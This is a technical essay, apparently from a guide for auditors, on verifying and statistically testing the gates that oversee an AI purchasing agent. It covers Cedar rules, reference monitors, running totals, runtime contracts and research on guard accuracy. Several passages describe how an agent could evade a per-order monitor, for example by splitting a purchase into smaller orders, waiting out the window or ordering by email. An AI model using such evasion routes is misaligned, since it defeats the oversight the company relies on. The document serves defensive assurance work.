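Tests check particular orders, while formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check a property for all of them. It works best when the company writes the gate's rules in a language designed for analysis. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for access rules, is a well-documented example. The purchasing rule might look like this in Cedar, with the amount in cents and the risk score as a percentage:

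```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"releaseOrder",
  resource
) when {
  resource.supplier in SupplierList::"approved" &&
  resource.currency == "EUR" &&
  resource.amountCents <= 500000 &&
  resource.riskPercent < 30
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and the gate's software would turn each denial into an escalation.

The engineer then states a property, for example:

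For every order *r*: if the gate releases *r*, then amount(*r*) ≤ €5,000.

To check it, software translates the rules into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The engineer asks the solver for an order over €5,000 that the gate releases. If the solver proves that no such order exists, the property holds for every supplier, amount and score. The solver treats the risk score as an arbitrary number, so even a wrong score from the risk model can't make the gate release an order that breaks a fixed rule.

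Now suppose someone adds a second "permit" rule for urgent orders and leaves out the supplier check. If the engineer asks whether every released order goes to an approved supplier, the solver will return a counterexample, such as an urgent order for €3,200 from supplier 5120. A solver can also compare the rules before and after an edit and produce an order for which the two versions give different decisions, which is useful evidence for change control.

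Solvers can do this reliably for Cedar because the language is limited and has no loops, for example. General-purpose code is harder to analyse, and engineers may need a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof people write. Cedar's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove facts about the language, including that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. These proofs apply to a model of Cedar, while companies run a separate program written in Rust. The developers have tested, but not proved, that the two agree, by running both on large numbers of random inputs and comparing the answers.

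An auditor also needs to know how the language handles errors. Cedar skips a rule if evaluating it causes an error. If the company had written the limit as a separate rule forbidding orders above €5,000, an order with no amount could cause an error in that rule, and Cedar would not block the order. With the "permit" rule above, the same error would leave the order with a buyer. Cedar's validator can warn about such errors in advance if the company declares which fields may be missing.

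### The reference monitor and what it can enforce

A proof about the rules is useful only if the agent can't bypass them. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, the component of a computer system that checks every attempt to access data. It had to meet three requirements, which apply equally well to an agent's gate.

The monitor must always be invoked. The company can give the purchasing system's credentials only to the gate, so that a direct call from the agent fails. An auditor can test this by trying such a call. The company also has to prevent the agent from bypassing the gate through email or buyers' logins.

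The monitor must be tamper-proof, so the agent must not be able to change the gate's code, the approved list, the settings file or the log. This is easy to get wrong if the agent can run commands on the same machine.

The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The fixed rules meet this requirement, but the model behind the risk score doesn't. The company can still run the fixed rules as a separate program that makes the final decision on releases, and treat the score as another untrusted input.

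Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that even a perfect monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes only the steps so far and can only stop the run. Safety properties are rules whose violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired by later steps. "Never release an order from an unapproved supplier" is a safety property, because the gate can stop the run just before the forbidden order.

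"The agent eventually orders the solvent that the factory needs" is not a safety property. A monitor can never establish a violation, because the agent might still place the order however long it has waited. Stopping the agent wouldn't get the solvent ordered either. A monitor also can't check "a supplier's country does not affect its ranking", because that requires comparing several runs and the monitor observes only one.

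### Two orders of €3,000

Suppose the agent splits a €6,000 solvent purchase into two €3,000 orders, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, both from the same approved supplier, so that neither exceeds the €5,000 limit.

No rule that checks orders one at a time can stop split purchases without also escalating legitimate orders. The gate's input for Tuesday's €3,000 order is the same whether or not Monday's order was placed. The gate must therefore either release the order, which lets the split succeed, or escalate it along with every legitimate single order like it. A lower limit doesn't help, since an agent with a €1,000 limit could split the purchase into six orders.

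Zhu and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. For some policies, a checker that uses only the current action and a fixed list of permitted actions can't both prevent every violation and allow every safe action. In their example, an agent may select a new version of a program and direct customers to it, but must record a review between those two steps if nobody has reviewed the new version. The checker can't detect a missing review because directing customers to the program is the same action with or without one.

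A limit on total spending is still a safety property, because any breach of the €5,000 limit happens at a specific order. The gate can therefore enforce the limit, but it needs a memory of past orders. Let *T* be the total value of the orders to one supplier that the gate has released by itself in the past seven days. The new rule releases an order only if *T* plus its amount is at most €5,000.

| Order | *T* before | *T* if released | Decision |
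|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 | Release |
| Tuesday, €3,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 | Escalate |
| Wednesday, €1,500 | €3,000 | €4,500 | Release |

Engineers can prove that *T* never exceeds €5,000, however many orders arrive. *T* starts at zero, the gate never releases an order that would take *T* above €5,000, and between orders *T* can only fall as old orders drop out of the seven days.

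The proof depends on two details that a programmer could easily miss. Amounts must not be negative, or a credit note entered as an order for −€4,000 would allow €9,000 of later purchases. The gate must also check and update *T* in a single step. Otherwise, if two orders arrived together, the gate could read a total of zero for each and release both.

The agent can still split an order by buying from two approved suppliers or by waiting eight days. A total for each material would catch the first method, and a longer period would make the second harder. Both changes would also send more good orders to the buyers, so the company has to choose how much splitting it will tolerate.

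A running total also triggers the gate late. By the time the gate escalates Tuesday's order, Monday's has gone out and the factory may have half the solvent it needs. Zhu and Wang's system avoids this by checking the agent's plan as well as its actions. Before starting on a new subgoal, the agent must submit a structured description of the action sequences it might take, and the checker rejects the subgoal if any of them would break the original task's limits. The system prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 test cases where the agent's plan drifted outside its task, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. But someone must first describe the task and its possible actions in a fixed vocabulary, which is easier for purchasing than for open-ended office work.

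### Run-time contracts for agents

Several research groups are building gates with this kind of memory. ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses contracts that pair an assumption with a guarantee. The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee covers what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. This helps an auditor because the report on a blocked action shows whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract.

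The software turns each contract into a small state machine that advances with every tool call, and it keeps counters for quantities such as the number of transfers. Before a call runs, the software works out the resulting state. If the call would permanently break the contract, the software blocks it, replaces it with a safe alternative or escalates it. Blocking can't enforce some obligations, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, so the software reminds the agent of them and records a failure if the session ends before the agent meets them. A solver also checks for contracts that contradict each other.

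Xiao and colleagues tested four kinds of violation in which each call was acceptable by itself, including a third transfer when the policy allowed two. ContrAgent caught all four, while a guard without memory would catch none. They then ran a customer-service agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, on both tasks that the written procedures permitted and tasks that they forbade.

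| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the instructions alone stopped 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Newer models may follow instructions better, but the contracts don't depend on the model following them. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

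The results were weaker on recorded runs by 23 models, where the same contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential reading of an action raised that figure by only 0.3 percentage points, so misread actions explain almost none of the misses. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to gaps in the contracts' coverage. A language model helped write the contracts, and people reviewed them. The researchers leave it to future work to establish whether fully automatic translation of policies is correct.

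ContrAgent would need additions to stop split orders. Its built-in quantities include the number of calls and the amount in the current call, but not a running sum of amounts. Its counters also belong to a session, so if an agent placed Tuesday's order in a new session, they would restart from zero unless the company loaded the old total.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which uses a solver to check each tool call against the history while the model is still generating the call. According to Xiao and colleagues, this requires token-by-token control over the model's output, which a company that rents a hosted model may not have. Agent-C's rules can refer to what tools returned earlier but not to the result of the current call. A rule could therefore require an approved quote before an order, but it could not require the supplier's confirmation to match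 the order.

### What a proof leaves open

Every proof about a gate has assumptions, and the evidence for them usually comes from outside the proof. Zhu and Wang state their eight assumptions unusually explicitly, and the table adapts five of them to the purchasing agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every protected action passes through the gate | The agent orders by email |
| The action that runs is the one the gate checked | Later software changes the quantity or converts the currency |
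| The model of each action covers its real effects | The supplier adds €2,000 for delivery |
| Checks, updates and actions happen in a fixed order without interruption | Someone removes a supplier between the check and the order |
| One person or body sets the agent's task | Two departments each give the agent a budget, and their limits conflict |

The gate also needs true inputs. An auditor can prove that the gate releases orders only to suppliers on the approved list, but the proof doesn't establish that anyone inspected those suppliers. The amount in the tool call comes from a language model that may have misread a price quote. Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and they leave it to others to defend that channel.

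A company can estimate how often such assumptions fail. Suppose the approved list is right for 99.9% of orders, the amount matches what the supplier will charge for 99.5%, and 99.99% of orders pass through the gate. The share for which all three hold is at least

0.999 + 0.995 + 0.9999 − 2 = 0.9939

In the worst case, the failures never overlap and affect 0.61% of orders, or 1,220 a year, even though the proof is perfect. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same bound in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* to combine three layers of checks, which cover the user's intent and policies, whether the surroundings are suitable, and the agent's physical movements. They argue that no single layer can do all three checks because the necessary information becomes available at different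 times. The argument is most convincing for robots, and the third layer is of little use in a purchasing office.

Reliable percentages are hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply directly. Conditions also change over time, and checks that rely on the same language model can all fail together. In groups of agents, messages can also mislead other agents. The company has to measure the percentages again whenever it changes its language model.

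A proof also cannot establish that the specification is right, so an auditor should read the property before the proof and try to think of a harmful sequence of orders that satisfies it.

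## Statistical tests of a learned check and its threshold

A proof can establish that the gate compares the risk score with the threshold correctly, but only tests on orders with known answers can show whether dangerous orders get high scores. For simplicity, suppose that all 2,000 bad orders a year satisfy both fixed rules, so the gate can stop them only by their score.

### Error rates at different thresholds

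Testers put the counts into a confusion matrix, a table that compares what the check did with what it should have done. Suppose the company tests 1,000 bad orders and 10,000 good ones with the threshold at 0.30:

| | Released | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad orders | 100 (false allows) | 900 |
| 10,000 good orders | 9,900 | 100 (false blocks) |

Each row gives an error rate, here 10% for false allows and 1% for false blocks. The company can expect similar rates in use if the orders are similar. Percentages calculated from the columns won't carry over, because the test contains a much larger share of bad orders than real purchasing does. In the test, 90% of the escalated orders are bad. In a real year, the check would escalate 1,800 bad orders and 1,980 good ones to buyers, so 48% would be bad.

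If the testers keep the scores, they can calculate both error rates for any threshold without running the check again. The best threshold depends on what each error costs. The table assumes that a buyer spends €10 worth of time on each escalated order and catches every bad one. The last three columns give the total yearly cost, in thousands of euros, for three possible costs of a false allow. All the figures are invented.

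| Threshold | False allow rate | False block rate | €500 each | €1,000 each | €10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 20% | 421 | 426 | **516** |
| 0.10 | 2% | 8% | 198 | **218** | 578 |
| 0.30 | 10% | 1% | **138** | 238 | 2,038 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.2% | 269 | 519 | 5,019 |

The same check has three different best thresholds, depending on the estimated cost of a false allow, so an auditor should ask who made that estimate and how. An average cost may also mislead, because some bad orders do far more harm than others. The company could use a stricter threshold for materials that go into medicines, but it would then need enough test cases for each threshold.

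Vendors often summarise a check with a single number. A common one is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad order gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that no company would use. Another is the F1 score, which gives the two kinds of error roughly equal weight. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested models that choose between options described in text and return a probability for each. When they set one model's threshold to maximise F1, it accepted 97.2% of its own answers, including 39 wrong ones, and sent only 14 correct ones for review. That is a poor balance if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than reviewing a correct one.

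### Is the score a probability?

If the score were an accurate probability that the order is bad, the company could calculate the best threshold directly. It should release an order when

probability that the order is bad < cost of an escalation ÷ cost of a false allow

With costs of €10 and €1,000, the formula gives a threshold of 0.01, but the best threshold in the €1,000 column is 0.10. Of the 14,020 orders a year that score between 0.10 and 0.30, only 160 (1.1%) are bad. The invented score is therefore poorly calibrated: its values don't match how often orders turn out to be bad. It still ranks orders well enough to be useful, but the company has to set the threshold from test results rather than the formula.

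Calibration varies widely between models. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) measured six fairly small open-weight language models, several of them from 2024, on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. Brom and Weigang tested Jev, a newer model trained to give accurate probabilities. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, but 4 of the 728 Portuguese answers to which it gave a probability of 1.00 were wrong.

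### Fixing the threshold before the final test

Suppose the company tries 50 thresholds on the same orders and keeps the most lenient one that meets its target. The measured rate at that threshold will tend to be lower than the true rate, because the threshold may have met the target partly by luck.

Brom and Weigang measured this effect by drawing thousands of samples from a known set of answers. For each sample, they picked the most lenient threshold that seemed to reach a target accuracy, then checked its accuracy on the whole set. In 147 of 190 evaluations, this method missed the target in clearly more than 5% of samples. In their main comparison, it missed in 39% to 53% of samples wherever the target was hard enough to matter.

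The usual remedy is to divide the labelled orders into three sets. Developers train the model on one, choose the threshold on another, and use the last for the final test. Before that test, the company should write down the model version, the threshold, the number of cases and the number of misses it will accept. If the check fails and the company adjusts the threshold, it needs new orders for the next test.

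### How many cases without a miss

Let *p* be the false allow rate that the company wants to rule out. If a check misses each bad order with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, it will get through *n* bad orders without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants this probability to be at most 5%, so that a check this bad would rarely pass:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

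*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that the false allow rate is below 0.1%, the company needs to test the check on 2,995 independent bad orders without a single miss. A limit of 1% requires 299 orders, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. The number is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the limit written as a decimal. Here, "95% confidence" means that a check with a false allow rate of 0.1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular check is good enough.

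A plan that allows one miss has to include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For *p* = 0.1%, a plan that allows no misses requires 2,995 cases, and a plan that allows one miss requires 4,742. The company must choose between the two plans in advance. If it starts with 2,995 cases and extends the test to 4,742 only when it sees one miss, a check with a false allow rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

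A check's false allow rate also has to be well below the limit for the check to have a good chance of passing. If the actual rate were 0.05%, half the limit, the check would handle 2,995 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

Only the bad orders in the test count towards the 2,995. Since only 1% of orders are bad, experts would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen orders, or 18 months of purchasing, to find enough. Using bad orders that buyers have already caught would take less work, but it leaves out the ones that everybody missed, which the check may also be more likely to miss. Small tests can't support strong claims even when the results are perfect. If Claude Code's check had stopped all 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, the company could only have ruled out a false allow rate above 5.6%.

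### Two false allows a year

With 2,000 bad orders a year, a false allow rate of 0.1% means two false allows a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour over the year's 8,760 hours. This is over twenty times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, which is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a function that has to act this often.

To reach that limit, the check would need a false allow rate of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 23,000 bad orders. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 68,400 bad orders without a miss, which is 34 years' worth.

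The comparison is only illustrative. IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures, and many false allows, such as a repeated order, would injure nobody. The company also has other safeguards. If its laboratory caught 96% of the bad orders that got past the gate, the gate and laboratory together would be just within the SIL 1 limit. The company would then also need evidence for the 96%, but that figure is much easier to test.

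### What breaks the calculation

The figure of 2,995 cases holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose the company has only 100 forged messages and asks a language model to reword each one 30 times. It now has 3,000 cases, but if the check treats all versions of a message alike, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent cases. With no misses, it would rule out a false allow rate above 3%, not 0.1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect on such assessments.

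The test cases must also resemble the ones the check will face. Brom and Weigang used English requests to set a threshold for Jev with a target accuracy of 95%, and the threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Ordinary typing mistakes were also enough to push accuracy below a target set on clean text. A purchasing company that tests its check on tidy English emails should therefore not assume the results hold for a hurried message from a supplier in Portugal.

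A check with a low overall error rate can still do much worse on one kind of case. If 5% of bad orders involve forged messages, and the check misses 2% of those and nothing else, its overall false allow rate is 0.1%. An attacker who learned of the weakness could send more forgeries, which would raise the overall rate without any change to the check. One model in Brom and Weigang's study had an average calibration error of 4.5 percentage points overall but 31 points on requests about dates and times. To rule out a false allow rate of 0.1% separately for wrong grades, repeated orders and forgeries, the company would need 2,995 cases of each.

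It is harder for an auditor to notice that a company has used one test set repeatedly. A check with a false allow rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the zero-miss test. If the company tested 20 versions with that rate and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The auditor should ask for a record of every run on the final test set, including the failures.

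Test cases may also have leaked into the training data, and the model may then have memorised the answers. Before training one of their models, Brom and Weigang searched a public dataset and removed 240 training examples that exactly matched test examples. A company can do the same for its own classifier, but to test a rented language model it needs orders newer than the model's training data.

A model can also exploit a flaw in the test. When Brom and Weigang gave two of their trained models an empty message and five possible meanings, the models still chose the right meaning 44% and 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, because they had learned which answers were common. A company can run a similar test by removing the email and the order details from its test cases. If the check still separates good orders from bad ones, it is using something else, such as a reference number that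 only the planted orders have.

A language model may give different answers to the same input. One run per order is enough to estimate the average false allow rate, but too little to identify the orders the check wrongly allows most often, which matter most if an agent or attacker can try again. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), repeated runs on a set of harmful prompts implied a 90% probability that at least one prompt got a safe response less than 2% of the time. Testers should therefore run each bad order several times and report the false allow rates of the worst orders as well as the average. Repeats don't add independent cases, so 300 orders run ten times each still count as 300 cases.

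### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Statisticians have developed methods that account for the possibility that a threshold chosen from many performed well by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The method works with any model, including one whose internals nobody can inspect.

For the purchasing agent, the company would list its candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the data. For each one, it would calculate the probability of seeing as few misses as it observed, or fewer, if the false allow rate were exactly 0.1%. If this probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the company tries the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. The table gives an invented result for 6,000 bad orders.

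| Threshold | Misses | Measured rate | Probability of so few misses at 0.1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | Pass |
| 0.010 | 1 | 0.017% | 1.7% | Pass |
| 0.015 | 2 | 0.033% | 6.2% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.020 | 4 | 0.067% | 28% | Not tested |
| 0.025 | 6 | 0.100% | 61% | Not tested |

The company would use a threshold of 0.010. Based on the measured rate alone, it would have chosen 0.025. The method needs no further correction for trying several thresholds, because the company can choose an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one on its list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

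A threshold of 0.010 would give the buyers a longer queue than a threshold of 0.05, which already sends them 39,600 good orders a year in the earlier table. Brom and Weigang found a similar trade-off when they set a target accuracy of 99% for Jev on Portuguese requests. When they chose its threshold from the measured accuracy, Jev handled 848 of every 1,000 requests by itself but missed the target in 39% of samples. When they used Learn then Test, Jev missed the target in 1.4% of samples but handled only 338 of every 1,000 requests by itself.

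Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, uses it to limit invented statements. Applied to the purchasing gate, the method picks the highest threshold for which

(number of misses + 1) / (number of bad orders + 1) ≤ 0.1%

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next bad order as a miss. With no misses, 999 bad orders are enough, about a third of the 2,995 that the zero-miss test requires. But the 0.1% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. A threshold set from one sample could miss considerably more than 0.1% of bad orders, and this method doesn't give 95% confidence that it won't.

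Conformal risk control also requires that making the threshold stricter never increases the error the company wants to limit. This holds for the false allow rate, since a stricter threshold can't release additional bad orders. It may not hold for the share of released orders that are bad, which can rise if a stricter threshold mostly holds back good orders. An auditor should check which of these quantities a guarantee covers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a simulation in which a method with a target of 10% kept the average error over all cases at 4.2%, counting cases on which it took no action as harmless, but had an error of 14.7% among the cases on which it acted.

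For the share of released orders that are bad, Kotte gives a simple test of whether a promise is possible at all. If a fraction μ of proposed orders is bad and the company wants at most a fraction α of released orders to be bad, it must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all orders. With μ at 1% and α at 0.1%, even a perfect check would have to escalate 1,802 orders a year. If a new language model raised μ to 3%, the minimum would be about 5,800.

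Both methods require the test orders to be representative of future ones. Learn then Test assumes that the orders are independent draws from the same source. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the cases. This means that if someone shuffled the test orders together with future orders, no statistical pattern should reveal which were which. A new kind of forgery would break this assumption, as would a new language model that makes different mistakes.

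A company can also break exchangeability by accident. Buyers see only the orders that the gate escalates, so those are the easiest to label. If the company uses only those orders to set the next threshold, its sample will leave out the bad orders that got low scores. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) warns that selecting cases this way disrupts exchangeability unless the method allows for it.

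The guarantees can fail badly when their assumption doesn't hold. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error exceeded its target in 14 of 16 trials. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in failed just as often. This was a severe test, because the target was 10% and the models' error rates on the new data were at least 40%. When the data changed more gradually, adjusting the threshold in this way reduced the share of failures from 60% to 4%.

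### The limits of testing

No realistic amount of testing can show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run it for 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) to see one failure, or for 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

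Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give it only even odds of running for another *t* hours without a failure. Roughly the same holds for test cases. After 2,995 bad orders without a miss, a company with no other evidence should expect about a 50% chance of at least one miss among the next 2,995 bad orders, which would arrive over about 18 months.

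Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. The purchasing check is such a system. It faces a bad order about once every four hours, but a computer might score one in a second and get through 68,400 in 19 hours. The company's difficulty is finding that many realistic bad orders and knowing the right answer for each. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software in general in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the simulation and the marking of the answers are correct. They also deny that their argument implies one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

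### Adding prior evidence

Testing is rarely the only evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor already believes. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop the method. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

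Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding goal ε. After *n* cases without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula assumes that if the developers met the goal, they only just met it, and that if they didn't, the rate is only just above *p*, where it is hardest to detect by testing. Suppose the goal for the purchasing check is a false allow rate of 0.01% and the claim is a rate of at most 0.1%. The table shows how many bad orders the check would have to catch without a miss to bring confidence in the claim to 95%.

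| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.01% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore replace most of the 2,995 cases, while weak prior evidence makes the requirement stricter. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A company could make a similar argument about its fixed rules, but would struggle to make it about a learned check, because nobody can verify one by reading it.

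Salako and Muhammad also show that, under this method, some prior beliefs make it impossible to justify the original claim after a single failure, however many later tests succeed. They cite earlier advice that developers who fix a fault and start testing again should, to be cautious, keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one of their examples, which uses an ordinary Bayesian method, a single failure raises the number of cases needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

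Old test results may reduce the testing a new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident to support a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The next version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. A company that replaces the model behind its risk score should therefore expect to repeat the full test unless it has very good evidence that the new model is no worse.

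## Experiments on automated guards and human approvers

A company's own tests give the best estimate of how its risk score will perform, but the company can run them only after it has built the gate. An auditor can learn earlier from published experiments where similar gates fail. Some of these experiments test automated guards (learned checks that judge an agent's actions), and others test the people who approve actions by hand.

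### Guards on fixed sets of actions

In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions had serious or irreversible effects, such as deleting an account or sending an email. Most of the leading models of the time caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions when given only descriptions of the labels.

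The researchers then trained a small model on part of the data. Before training, it caught about 20% of high-risk actions. Afterwards it caught 90% on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data had left out. Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, so the 60% figure is mainly of historical interest. The drop on unfamiliar kinds of website matters more to a drug manufacturer, because if a vendor trained its guard on consumer websites, the training data may not have included any orders for solvent.

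The often-cited benchmark *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) tested 16 agents without guards, and none reached a safety score of 60%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 2,000 test cases in 349 environments. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, so their scores are weak evidence of how safe today's agents are.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard to judge each tool call before it runs. In one test, on 1,220 calls from a benchmark kept out of training, TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in the same test, but by the same calculation it also flagged 62% of the safe ones. When the researchers passed a guard's warnings back to the agent instead of stopping the task, harmful calls fell by 65%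 on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks.

TS-Guard did far worse when other researchers tested it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave it 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request, files and command, but harmless code inside the tool. TS-Guard blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins, so its decisions did not help distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

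### What the guard can see

TS-Guard had little chance of telling the two versions apart in that test, because it read the same text in both. A stricter guard would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues had a current language model judge the commands from the full conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions.

The researchers' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives the same model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects also reduced harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

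The purchasing company can't take back an order once it has gone to the supplier, but it could first create each order as a draft in a copy of the purchasing system and give the risk model the result, including the total with delivery, the stock level after arrival and the bank account that would receive the money. A draft might show that the agent had ordered 200 drums instead of 200 litres, which the fixed rules would miss if the solvent were cheap enough.

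A guard also needs to know the rules. Yang and colleagues, whose work showed how much depends on unstated limits, tested the permission checkers in three programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. With users' original requests, the results were poor:

| Checker | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
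| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Of the three, two blocked permitted actions more often than forbidden ones, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Supplying the missing rules helped greatly, but some decisions required facts as well as rules. In one kind of task, the agent cancelled computing jobs by number, and the number alone didn't show whose job it was. Even with the rules, a set of ten model configurations missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations. Adding the results of the agent's earlier look-ups reduced misses to 4%.

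The agents also behaved better when they were given the rules. In 384 new runs with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. The purchasing company should therefore give its rules to both the agent and the gate, and still enforce them in the gate.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents find out for themselves what they are allowed to do. In one example, an accounts-payable agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient, who has passed verification in the first version of the task and failed it in the second. The agent must check this before it opens the recipient's confidential bank record. It passes only if it completes the payment in the first version and neither pays nor opens the record in the second.

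The best of 11 model configurations, which included GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4, passed 59.8% of 100 such pairs. The researchers used trial runs with models to decide which tasks to keep, so an ordinary office would probably see fewer failures. The pattern of failures is more useful than the pass rate. Across all models, 78.3% of violations involved looking at protected records too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. In a separate set of 12 tasks, telling the agents which checks to perform, but not the results, raised four models' success rates from 31–86% to 97–100%.

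The purchasing gate would not catch the agent reading a record too early, because it checks only orders. If some supplier records are confidential, the company needs a gate on the tool that opens them.

An agent may correctly refuse a request for the wrong reason. *SudoBench* (2026), another test of authorization, used a language model to classify 500 refusals by agents. In about 72% of them the agent cited its lack of permission, in 10% it gave an unrelated reason, and the rest were unclear. The scoring could count a refusal as a success whatever its reason. If the purchasing check holds a forged order only because the reference number has an odd format, a forgery with a normal reference number may get through.

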